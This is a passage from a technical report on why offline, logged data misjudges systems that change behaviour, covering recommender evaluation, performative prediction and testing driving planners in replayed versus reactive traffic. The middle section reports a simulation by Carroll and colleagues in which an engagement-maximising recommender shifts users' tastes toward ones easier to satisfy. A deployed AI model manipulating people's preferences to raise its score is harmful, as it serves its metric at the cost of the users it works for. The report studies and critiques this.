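The difference is 0.27, and collecting more data under the old algorithm won't reduce it. Using other weights based on the song and the listener won't help either. If every listener has a 30% chance of liking the song, any such weighted average will be about 0.30. An analyst could get 0.57 by counting each like about 3.1 times as heavily as each visit without a like, but would need to know the answer already to choose that number.

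Steering can raise or lower a song's like rate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives the example of a listener who skips a "guilty pleasure" song they enjoy because they worry about getting too many similar songs later. A new algorithm could therefore raise the like rate of one song and lower that of another. The old log might then rank the songs incorrectly, which it would not do if the new algorithm raised every like rate by the same factor.

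A live trial would find the 57%, but the developer could still misread it. The listeners in the example enjoy the song exactly as much as before and press "like" more often only because they think doing so will be useful. Cen and colleagues warn that a platform could roll out a new algorithm because it drew more clicks, when users were clicking to get away from what it recommended.

### The Lucas critique

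Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. Governments at the time evaluated new policies by putting them into equations that economists had fitted to past data.

Lucas objected that the equations summarize decisions by people who are trying to do well for themselves. Their best choice depends on what they expect, which in turn depends on the government's policy. A change of policy will therefore change the equations too.

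The standard example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which low unemployment went with high inflation. The pattern was real, but it depended on what people expected at the time. If a government relied on this pattern and accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment for good, workers and firms would come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment would disappear.

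In this report's notation, the mistake is to estimate p(u | h, a) under one π and then use it under another. Drivers who learn to push in front of cautious automated cars would cause the same problem. The critique doesn't show how much behavior will change in a given case, so that has to be measured.

Some economists responded by modeling things they thought policy would not change, such as people's tastes and the available technology, and working out from these how people would behave under a new policy. A music service taking this approach would model what listeners want to hear and what they believe about the algorithm, then work out how they would use the like button. The approach works only if what listeners want to hear stays the same.

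### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the thing it predicts. In a review of the field, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will equal the outcome it causes.

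Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its performative risk, which is its average error ℓ on D(θ), the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ)

Now let φ be the old model, which produced the log. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the new model's performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the new model's error on the old data, which is all an ordinary offline test measures. The bracket is the change in error caused by the data shifting in response to the new model. The log from φ generally contains no information about the bracket.

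An example adapted from a coin-flip problem in Perdomo and colleagues shows how much the bracket can matter. Suppose there are two equally large groups of songs, and listeners left to themselves like 70% of the songs in one group and 30% in the other. The old model predicted 50% for every song and had no influence. With a new model, a song's like rate rises by a fifth of a percentage point for each point its prediction is above 50%, perhaps because the service displays it more prominently, and falls by the same amount for each point below. The table compares three models by their average squared error. It shows only their predictions for the popular group, because those for the other group mirror them.

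| Predicted like rate | Actual like rate once in use | Error on the old log | Error once in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

Ranking the models by their fit to the old log puts them in exactly the wrong order. The 70% model fits best but does worst in use. The 75% model's predictions come true, which makes it what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. The 83% model is performatively optimal, meaning it has the lowest possible error in use, even though its predictions are too high. It pushes people's responses further from 50–50, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

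A developer could keep retraining the model on the latest data. In the example, the prediction would go from 70% to 74% to 74.8% and settle at 75%, so retraining leads to the stable model rather than the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error function is well behaved and the data don't shift too much when the model changes. Otherwise the model may switch back and forth forever.

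Low error is also a doubtful goal if a model can achieve it by changing people. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, regardless of how the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

In their basic theory, Perdomo and colleagues leave out gradual adaptation by assuming that the same model always produces the same data, whether people started using it yesterday or a year ago. Later researchers have relaxed this assumption.

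### Estimating changes in taste from logs

The listeners who pressed "like" strategically may have kept the same tastes, but a recommender may also change people's tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to predict such changes from logs before anyone uses the new recommender. They train a neural network on users' histories to learn how tastes change, whereas Krauth and colleagues wrote their own equations for this.

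The log contains the lists of items that each user saw and the item they picked from each list. The method works as follows:

1. The network takes a user's history and estimates how likely each possible set of tastes is.
2. A fixed formula, called the choice model, converts those tastes and the next list into a probability for each item.
3. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the picks that users really made.
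4. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it produce a list, draw a pick from the predicted probabilities, add both to the history, and repeat. Averaging many runs gives the expected path of users' tastes.

With *v* standing for a user's tastes, the prediction is

P(pick | list, history) = Σᵥ P(pick | list, v) · P(v | history)

The first factor in the sum is the choice model, which the researchers have to assume because nobody can observe tastes directly. In their experiments, the more an item matches a user's current tastes, the more likely the user is to pick it. The Blink-182 listener doesn't choose this way, so the network would estimate that they liked the song. Carroll and colleagues tried a wrong choice model and found that the estimates were still fairly accurate. They add that poor predictions of users' picks may be a sign of a bad choice model. But a strategic listener can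 be quite predictable until the algorithm changes, so good predictions on the old log would not rule out a bad choice model.

The method also assumes that a recommender affects people only through the lists it shows them. In effect, it treats adaptation as a reaction to a long history, which covers people who learn from their feed what to expect but not those who read about the algorithm in the news. The log needs to come from many different recommenders, so that the new recommender doesn't produce user histories unlike any the network was trained on.

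Carroll and colleagues tested all of this only on simulated users, because they had to know users' true tastes to check the estimates. Their log contained 10,000 histories of ten steps each. The network predicted fairly well how tastes would develop under a recommender that showed random items, although that recommender had produced none of the training data.

The researchers then compared how different recommenders affected users' tastes. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next pick. But judged by users' original tastes, its items scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the other recommender's. It had moved users toward tastes that were easier to satisfy. When the researchers penalized it for changing tastes, its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score on users' original tastes rose to 6.21.

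These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people, so the researchers also trained and scored recommenders using only the network that had learned from the log. The score combined engagement with closeness to users' original and natural tastes. The network ranked the recommenders correctly. Its estimate for the penalized one was 15.15, close to the true score of 15.52, but its estimate for the unpenalized one, which changed tastes the most, was 7.17, more than twice the true score of 3.36.

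Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain by changing users' tastes. They expect real people's tastes to change in more complicated ways. With real users, a developer could check whether the network predicts their choices, but not whether it is right about their tastes.

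## Scoring driving software against a recorded driver's path

Developers can't put a new planner on the road every time they change it, and even simulated drives take hours. Many therefore start with an open-loop test, which compares the planner's intended path over the next few seconds with the recorded driver's. As in log replay, nobody reacts to the planner. The planner also never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes, which would make the test misleading even on an empty road.

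### Distance from the recorded path

The usual measure is displacement error, also called L2 error, which is the average straight-line distance between the planned and recorded positions:

displacement error = (1/n) Σ ‖pₜ − qₜ‖

Here pₜ is the planned position at time *t*, qₜ is the recorded position, and *n* is the number of moments compared. Researchers often compute it on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore, for the next one, two and three seconds.

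An invented example shows how the measure can rate a crash above safe driving. A recorded driver is traveling at 10 meters per second, 12 meters behind a cyclist riding at half that speed. The driver overtakes, leaving a gap of 0.8 meters. Plan A copies the driver's speed but runs one meter closer to the cyclist and hits them. Plan B follows the driver's line but brakes and stays behind the cyclist.

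| Seconds ahead | Recorded driver's distance | Plan A's error | Plan B's distance | Plan B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 1 m | 9 m | 1 m |
| 2 | 20 m | 1 m | 16 m | 4 m |
| 3 | 30 m | 1 m | 21 m | 9 m |
| Average | | 1 m | | 4.7 m |

Plan B is safe, but its error is almost five times as large.

Researchers usually also report a collision rate, by checking whether the planned path overlaps the recorded positions of other road users. This would catch plan A, but the check can be crude. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that the common version, which divides the road into half-meter squares, reported collisions in about 2% of the human drivers' own paths, although none had crashed. Planners' collision rates differed by much less than that. The gap between rates of 0.19% and 0.14% was only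 two or three samples out of 4,819.

### Good scores without cameras

Zhai and colleagues at Baidu also built a planner that used no camera images, only the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, plus a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error on nuScenes was 0.29 meters, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two well-known planners that use cameras. The command revealed part of the answer, because it was "left" whenever the recorded driver ended up more than two meters to the left three seconds later. Without the command, the error was still only 0.35 meters. Zhai and colleagues called their planner an "impractical toy" and presented it as a warning about the test.

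In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues removed the recent path from the inputs, since a human driver had produced it, but kept the command. They also got an error of 0.35 meters. UniAD's error fell from 1.03 to 0.46 meters once its planning module received data on the car's own motion. Giving VAD blank images barely worsened its planned paths, but setting its speed input to 100 meters per second made them absurd. The dependence on speed was still a research problem in 2025, when *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* reported that VAD's error rises by more than 800% if its speed input is set to zero.

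This happens because cars mostly carry on as they were. In 73.9% of the nuScenes data the driver is going straight, and continuing at the current speed gives an error of 0.83 meters. Recommending popular news stories did well in offline tests for a similar reason. Li and colleagues did expose the weakness of their blind planner with a different measure, how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road. The rate was 2.93% for the blind planner and 1.59% for the version of UniAD with motion data.

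### How errors accumulate

In open-loop testing, the planner always starts each prediction from a good position because a competent driver has been driving until then. In use, it would start from wherever its own last few decisions had put the car.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared 45 models' steering errors on recorded drives with how often they completed trips by themselves. The models were trained to imitate an automated expert in CARLA, a driving simulator. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between the two measures had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Two models had similar steering errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. It typically crashed because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, and such a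 brief error hardly affects the average steering error.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added recordings from two cameras pointed 30 degrees to either side. These recordings show roughly what a car sees when it is no longer facing the right way, so they test whether a model can recover.

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) calls the problem distribution shift. A model has to "respond to situations its own driving leads to", and its training data may not include them. If the expert always kept to the middle of the lane, the data contains no examples of steering back to it.

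Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Suppose a drive consists of *T* decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In situations that the expert met, the planner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε. If J(π) is the planner's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's, then

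J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

At each of the *T* steps, the planner has at most a probability ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went and its training did not cover, so at worst its cost is 1 at every remaining step. At most *T* steps remain, which gives a bound of T × ε × T.

In a ten-second drive with ten decisions a second, *T* is 100. If ε is 1 in 1,000, an open-loop test would find an average of 0.1 mistakes per drive. The bound allows an extra cost of up to 10, which is what the planner would incur by driving as badly as possible for one second. For a drive twice as long, the open-loop figure doubles to 0.2, but the bound quadruples to 40.

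This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the cost does grow with the square of *T*. It grows only in proportion to *T* if the planner's error rate is also low in the situations its own driving leads to, and if the expert could recover from any of its mistakes within a few steps. They therefore propose letting the planner drive, asking the expert what they would have done in each situation that arises, and adding those answers, which a fixed recording can't supply, to the training data.

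In more recent theory, whether errors compound depends on the type of action and on the training. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that with continuous actions, such as steering, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die out, if the imitator's actions depend smoothly and deterministically on its current state. They also show that plain imitation works well when the expert's demonstrations are varied enough. For discrete choices, such as the next word in a text, they cite work showing that a suitable training objective can sometimes prevent errors from compounding.

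None of these proofs involves another person. A planner on an empty road could drift a little toward the curb, reach a position the recorded driver was never in, and then drift further. So if a planner scores well in an open-loop test and then crashes in a simulator, the crash alone is not evidence about how people react.

### A four-second drive

*NAVSIM* (2024) is a benchmark designed to keep the convenience of open-loop testing without rewarding planners merely for resembling the recorded driver. The planner receives real sensor data and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulated car, whose position is updated ten times a second, then follows this path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner gets no new information during those four seconds and cannot revise its path.

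The score depends on what happens during those four seconds:

score = NC × DAC × (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · C) / 12

NC falls to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC falls to 0 if it leaves the drivable area, so either failure makes the whole score 0. EP is the car's progress along the route as a share of the safe maximum estimated by a rule-based planner. TTC is 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision, assuming it keeps its current speed and direction. C measures comfort. In the cyclist example, plan A gets 0. If plan B makes 70% of the possible progress and passes the other checks, it gets (3.5 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.875, so NAVSIM ranks the two plans correctly.

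NAVSIM also removed scenes that were too easy. A planner that kept the same speed and direction scored 79% on the full dataset but 22% on the remaining scenes. A planner given only the car's own motion and the navigation goal scored 65.6%, compared with about 84% for planners with cameras.

NAVSIM's developers ran 151 planners in the nuPlan simulator to test whether their new score predicts closed-loop results. For every type of planner, NAVSIM's score tracked the closed-loop score better than a displacement-based score did. The other cars in the simulator normally replayed their recorded movements. Replacing them with cars that followed a simple reactive rule had "little effect on the correlation". Such simple reactions therefore explain little of the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop scores in this study. The developers acknowledge that NAVSIM omits reactions and accumulating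 errors, and encourage researchers to use closed-loop simulators as well.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive is one such closed-loop test, with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The simulated cars around the car being tested respond to it. The score for each route is the share completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (May 2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published results from the two benchmarks and found eight planners with complete scores on both. All scores in the table are out of 100.

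| Planner | NAVSIM overall | NAVSIM collisions (NC) | NAVSIM progress (EP) | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

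The rank correlation between the overall NAVSIM score and the Bench2Drive score was 0.90, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. The two benchmarks put 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order. Displacement error did much worse on a partly different set of seven planners. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop scores, although the figures they list give about −0.14. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1, since lower error should go with better driving. With only seven planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

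So some open-loop scores do predict closed-loop ones, but some parts of the NAVSIM score did so better than others. The correlation was 0.83 for progress and only 0.45 for collisions. One reason is that all eight planners had similar collision scores, between 97.8 and 99.5. Another is that a single planner can change the correlation substantially in such a small sample. Without SafeDrive, the collision correlation would be about 0.67.

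SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, and Wang and colleagues' explanation for this doesn't fit the table very well. They attribute it to caution, which is rewarded on NAVSIM but penalized on Bench2Drive when the car drives too slowly. Guan and colleagues likewise warn that a planner too focused on avoiding immediate collisions may "freeze or crawl". But Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two planners that overtook SafeDrive, made less progress on NAVSIM than SafeDrive did. Wang and colleagues also say they used a version of the Bench2Drive score in which slow driving is reported separately and the time limit is relaxed.

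The disagreement between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive may have other causes. A planner that is slightly slow for four seconds loses few points on NAVSIM, but on a longer route it may miss a green light and fall further behind. Simulated drivers may also brake or swerve when the ego vehicle cuts in, while recorded drivers never react to it. Bench2Drive also requires converting the planner's path into steering and braking commands, which adds errors. Because the benchmarks differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show how much of the disagreement comes from other drivers' reactions. Some of it may be chance, because the same model's Bench2Drive score varies by about five points between runs.

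*DriveHierarchy* (2026) compares open-loop and closed-loop results for 15 vision-language models, which take images and text as input. In the open-loop part, the models answer questions about recorded scenes instead of having their paths scored. In the closed-loop part, they drive in 100 simulated scenarios. The rank correlation between question scores and driving scores was 0.664 for questions about what is in the scene, 0.596 for questions that require combining several views or moments, and 0.418 for questions about how events unfold, including what other road users will do next. With 15 models, a correlation below about 0.52 could easily be chance. The models also drove very badly. The best averaged 12.6 points and nine of the 15 averaged less than 1.3, so the ranking is weak evidence about competent drivers.

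One of its experiments is more informative than the correlations. The researchers trained a model further on the kinds of question where it was furthest behind, but not on the driving scenarios. Its driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0, so better open-loop skills can improve closed-loop driving, at least from a very low starting point.

In both studies, however, a program controlled the other road users in the closed-loop test. Suppose the simulated drivers always brake for a car that pushes in, but half of real drivers would not. A planner that pushes in could then score well on NAVSIM, because the recorded drivers happened to leave a gap, and on Bench2Drive, because the simulated drivers brake to make one. The two scores would agree, but both would overstate how well the planner drives among real drivers.

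Researchers now often report both kinds of score. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), for example, adds a photorealistic simulator with reactive traffic to its NAVSIM tests. Comparisons with real driving are less common. Codevilla and colleagues wrote in 2018 that repeating their study with physical vehicles would be very valuable. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still called it unclear whether offline tests adequately reflect how driving models perform on the road.

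## Driving software among replayed and simulated traffic

A tester can isolate the effect of other drivers' reactions by running the same planner twice from the same starting point and changing only the traffic. In November 2026, researchers at Tongji University reported an experiment close to this in *AETHER*.

They built 3D reconstructions of 55 scenes from the nuScenes recordings. A reconstruction can produce the camera images and laser-scanner readings that a car would get in places the recording car never went. Four planners, including UniAD and VAD, drove every scene three times for up to 12 seconds, once from the recorded starting state and twice from a slightly shifted one. Four runs failed for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs of episodes.

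In one half of each pair, all vehicles except the ego vehicle repeated their recorded movements. In the other half, the same vehicles followed their recorded paths and speeds but braked if the ego vehicle or another vehicle got in the way, and later caught up with their recorded timetable. The recorded pedestrians could not react in either half.

### Who was at fault

Under replay, between 39% and 47% of each planner's episodes ended in a collision. The researchers blamed the planner for a collision unless the ego vehicle was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. By this rule, 195 of the 656 replay episodes contained a collision that was not the planner's fault, compared with only 9 episodes in reactive traffic.

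Of the replay collisions that were not the planner's fault, 98% were rear-end collisions, but most of that figure follows from the researchers' rule for assigning fault. The ego vehicle was standing still in only 10% of these collisions, and under the rule the other 90% had to be rear-end collisions. The ego vehicle had braked hard in the two seconds before the collision in only 6% of cases, so sudden stops did not cause most of these crashes. In a typical example, UniAD drove a little slower than the recorded car had, and the car behind kept its recorded speed and ran into it after 5.75 seconds. In reactive traffic, the car behind braked and the episode ran to its time limit.

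Caesar and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that most failures in closed-loop simulation come from replayed vehicles driving into the ego vehicle.

Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 under replay to 139 in reactive traffic. The difference is four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +10, so it may be due to chance. The researchers write in their abstract that replay leads to "under-counting collisions caused by the ego itself", which is a stronger claim than this result supports. They may be right, since the rate rose for all four planners. But the reactive version also added vehicles wherever traffic was thin, which could explain some of the rise.

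The four planners ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic, although the data could not reliably separate adjacent planners. Replay was about as useful as simulated traffic for finding the best of these planners, but it was badly misleading about how often they crash and why.

A tester could try to correct the replay result by ignoring collisions that are not the planner's fault. Here that would have left 113 episodes, fairly close to the 139 in reactive traffic. But it would also mean ignoring collisions where the planner pulls out slowly in front of a faster car and gets hit from behind, which many people would call the planner's mistake.

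The drop from 195 to 9 also doesn't show how often real drivers would have hit the ego vehicle. The simulated drivers observe the ego vehicle every quarter of a second and are never distracted by phones, so frequent rear-end collisions with it would be surprising. The researchers write that "whether reactive traffic matches real driving is untested".

The reconstructed camera images are another source of error because they get worse as the ego vehicle moves away from its recorded path. The researchers therefore marked each moment as trusted or not, based on the vehicle's distance from that path. In reactive traffic, 64% of the collisions that were the planner's fault happened at trusted moments. In the other 36%, the planner may have been reacting to a poor image. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) kept another car's movements identical and changed only how it was drawn, and the number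 of collision-free runs rose from 12 to 34 out of 54.

### A rule for following the car ahead

The braking in *AETHER* comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000 in a study of congested traffic. It is the standard way to make simulated cars react. The model gives a car's acceleration as

acceleration = A · [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / g)²]

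Here *v* is the car's speed, *v₀* the speed its driver would like, *g* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *A* the strongest acceleration the driver uses. The first fraction stops the car from accelerating once it reaches the desired speed. The second makes it brake when the gap is too short compared with *s\**, the gap the driver wants:

s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(A·b))

The wanted gap is the sum of a minimum distance *s₀*, the distance the car covers in *T* seconds, and an extra margin if the car is approaching the vehicle ahead at a relative speed of Δv. The constant *b* is a comfortable rate of braking. *AETHER* sets *s₀* to 2.5 meters, *T* to 1.2 seconds, *A* to 2 meters per second squared, and *b* to 3 meters per second squared.

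Suppose a car is traveling at its desired speed of 10 meters per second, 20 meters behind the ego vehicle. In the recording, both cars kept the same speed. The new planner drives at only 6 meters per second, so the car behind is closing in at 4 meters per second. Under replay it keeps going and hits the ego vehicle after five seconds. With the IDM, the wanted gap is

2.5 + 10 × 1.2 + (10 × 4) / (2√6) ≈ 22.7 meters

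and the acceleration is

2 × [1 − 1 − (22.7 / 20)²] ≈ −2.6 meters per second squared

The driver brakes fairly gently, and eventually settles about 10 meters behind the ego vehicle at 6 meters per second.

If the ego vehicle instead cuts in 8 meters ahead of the same car, at the same speed, the formula gives about −6.6, which is hard braking. Every simulated driver with these settings will brake this hard every time. None will speed up to close the gap, as some drivers in the highway example did. In the response rule p(u | h, a), the IDM lets the human action *u* depend on the agent's action *a*, but for any given *h* and *a* it assigns probability 1 to a single *u*.

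The model also covers only a small part of what drivers do. *nuPlan-R* points out that an IDM car responds to the vehicle in front of it and to little else. It doesn't swerve or change lanes, and at a junction it may take the right of way as if the ego vehicle were not there. nuPlan's developers left pedestrians and cyclists out of their reactive traffic because, as they explain in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the behavior of such road users "is often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

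The choice of reactive traffic can change test results substantially. When *AETHER* replaced its own traffic with three IDM cars per scene, about half of the episodes switched between collision and no collision, compared with only 5% to 6% when it repeated the same test. UniAD's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.59 with the replacement. The replacement changed the number of cars as well as their behavior, so the effect of behavior alone is probably smaller.

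### Traffic models learned from recordings

Many researchers now train a neural network to simulate the other drivers. The network receives the map and the recent movements of all the vehicles in a recorded scene, and learns to predict what each vehicle did next. In a simulation, the tester gives it the current scene, including the position the new planner has moved the ego vehicle to. The network moves the other cars, the planner moves the ego vehicle, and the cycle repeats.

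Two designs are common. Next-token models divide driving into a vocabulary of short movements and predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. Diffusion models turn random noise step by step into a plausible path. Unlike the IDM with fixed settings, both can produce several responses to the same situation.

*nuPlan-R* puts a diffusion model into the nuPlan simulator. To save computing time, it controls only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle, which it picks by distance, speed and direction. The others follow the recording. The researchers tested the same planners in IDM traffic and in this learned traffic. The table shows results for a set of difficult scenes, scored out of 100.

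| What drives the ego vehicle | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (rules plus a learned correction) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| The recorded human path | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The two rule-based planners beat all the learned ones in IDM traffic, but Diffusion Planner and PlanTF overtook them in learned traffic. On randomly chosen scenes, the changes were smaller and PDM-Closed still came first.

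The researchers conclude that rule-based planners take advantage of simplistic traffic, and that learned planners deal better with realistic interaction. This has some support, because PDM-Closed uses the IDM to generate its own candidate plans, and the simulated drivers in IDM traffic follow the same model. But learned planners may benefit from learned traffic in a similar way. Diffusion Planner and the new traffic model are both diffusion models trained on recorded driving. Not every learned planner improved, either, as RasterModel did slightly worse.

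The human driver scores low in IDM traffic because the recorded human can't respond to the IDM cars, not because the human drove badly. The tester moves the ego vehicle along the path the human took among the real cars, but the IDM cars, which start in the same places as the real ones, soon behave differently. Replaying recorded traffic around a new driver fails for the same reason, with the roles reversed. *CaRL* reports a similar drop on another set of scenes, from 93.5 in replayed traffic to 80.3 in IDM traffic.

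*nuPlan-R* does not report planner scores in replayed traffic, but *PlanAgent* (2024) does for the same set of difficult scenes. The two papers' scores in IDM traffic match almost exactly, so their results are probably comparable. The recorded human path scored 86.0 in replayed traffic and 85.9 in learned traffic. PDM-Closed scored 65.1 and 67.3, respectively. In both cases, learned traffic gave nearly the same score as replay, while IDM traffic gave a different one.

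One explanation is that replay was closer to real traffic than the IDM was, at least in these scenes. Another is that the learned traffic is partly replay in a different form, since it was trained mostly to reproduce what drivers did, and many of its cars still follow the recording. We can't tell from these scores which explanation is right, because nobody knows how the planners would have scored among real drivers.

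### When the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path

A learned traffic model estimates the response rule from a log, so it has the same problem as the junction example. If every recorded lane change was into a gap of more than 20 meters and a new planner moves into a gap of 8 meters, the model has to extrapolate how other drivers would respond.

The simulated pedestrians that *AETHER* can add to a scene are a real example. The researchers estimated how readily people step into the road from 7,147 recorded decisions. They also wanted the pedestrians to respond when a car gives way, but this happened in only 1.2% of the recorded decisions, so they chose the strength of the response themselves instead of estimating it from the recordings. They made a pedestrian about 7.4 times as likely to step out at any given moment if a car is giving way, which may be reasonable.

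Zhang and colleagues tested how well learned models cope with such situations, using the 2,636 scenes in which the ego vehicle's path differs from the recorded one. They counted the other vehicles that were at fault in a collision with the ego vehicle. Replay averaged 0.98 per scene. They then tested six learned models in two ways. In the usual realism test, the model controls every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, and scores well by staying close to the recording. In the reaction test, the ego vehicle follows its new path regardless of the model's predictions.

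| Traffic model | Average distance from the recording | Collisions per scene, realism test | Collisions per scene, reaction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |

All six models reacted much better than replay did, but the ones that stayed closest to the recording were not always the best at reacting. MTR strayed further from the recording than CTG but had less than a quarter as many collisions in the reaction test. Zhang and colleagues also cite CATK, which was slightly more realistic than SMART but slightly worse at reacting. This example is weak because the two differed by about two collisions across all 2,636 scenes.

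Overall, realism and reaction were somewhat related, since the three most realistic models also had the fewest collisions. The clearest exception is replay, which matches the recording exactly but reacts worst of all.

For the three most realistic models, collisions were between 11 and 15 times as common in the reaction test as in the realism test. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. A model trained to fit the log has had little training on an ego vehicle that departs from it. Extrapolation is probably only part of the reason. When the model also controls the ego vehicle, it can coordinate all the cars, because its prediction of what the ego vehicle will do is always correct. Zhang and colleagues also selected the new paths so that another road user would have to get out of the way.

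A low collision count also doesn't show that a model behaves like people. MTR avoided almost as many collisions as the best models, but its cars made physically implausible turns at a rate of 14%. Nobody recorded how real drivers responded to these new paths, so Zhang and colleagues could only check whether the simulated drivers stayed safe, obeyed the rules and moved in physically plausible ways. A model in which everyone always braked perfectly would do very well on these checks, even if real drivers would sometimes brake imperfectly.

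Tuning traffic models for higher realism scores can even make their reactions worse. In the reaction test, models generally did better when they updated their predictions more than once a second, because they could respond sooner to what the ego vehicle was doing. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a popular contest for realistic traffic models, updating less often gives better scores. The model controls every car in that contest, so frequent updates add little new information and let small errors build up.

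Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, found that the contest's realism score also rewards a model for reproducing whatever is in the recording, including mistakes. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labeling errors. A hypothetical driver who copied the recorded people exactly, except that it never crashed or left the road, would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

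### The case for replay

Some researchers deliberately use replay. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from more than 100 hours of video that roadside cameras recorded at 15 intersections in Beijing. They recreated the intersections in the CARLA simulator, selected 800 short scenes, and let planners drive among vehicles and pedestrians that follow their recorded paths.

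They give several reasons for not making the traffic reactive. Simulating a response from everyone at the crowded intersections would take too long. A model might also replace the real recorded movements with less realistic ones. They consider existing reactive models "immature", because these can behave erratically at busy intersections and there is no reliable way to check that their interactions are realistic.

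The last reason is the most convincing. Anyone who replaces a recording with a model needs evidence that the model reacts as people do, and neither *AETHER* nor Zhang and colleagues had any. A tester who uses replay at least knows that the cars don't react, and can easily recognize many of the resulting false collisions. But if a planner does well in simulated traffic because the simulated drivers yield too readily, the tester can't tell from the results.

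The argument from computing time is weaker. In *AETHER*, moving all the road users and checking for collisions took about 0.08 of the 1.97 seconds in each step. Producing images and running the planner took nearly all the rest. A large neural network controlling the road users at a crowded intersection would take longer, but a simple rule such as the IDM would add little.

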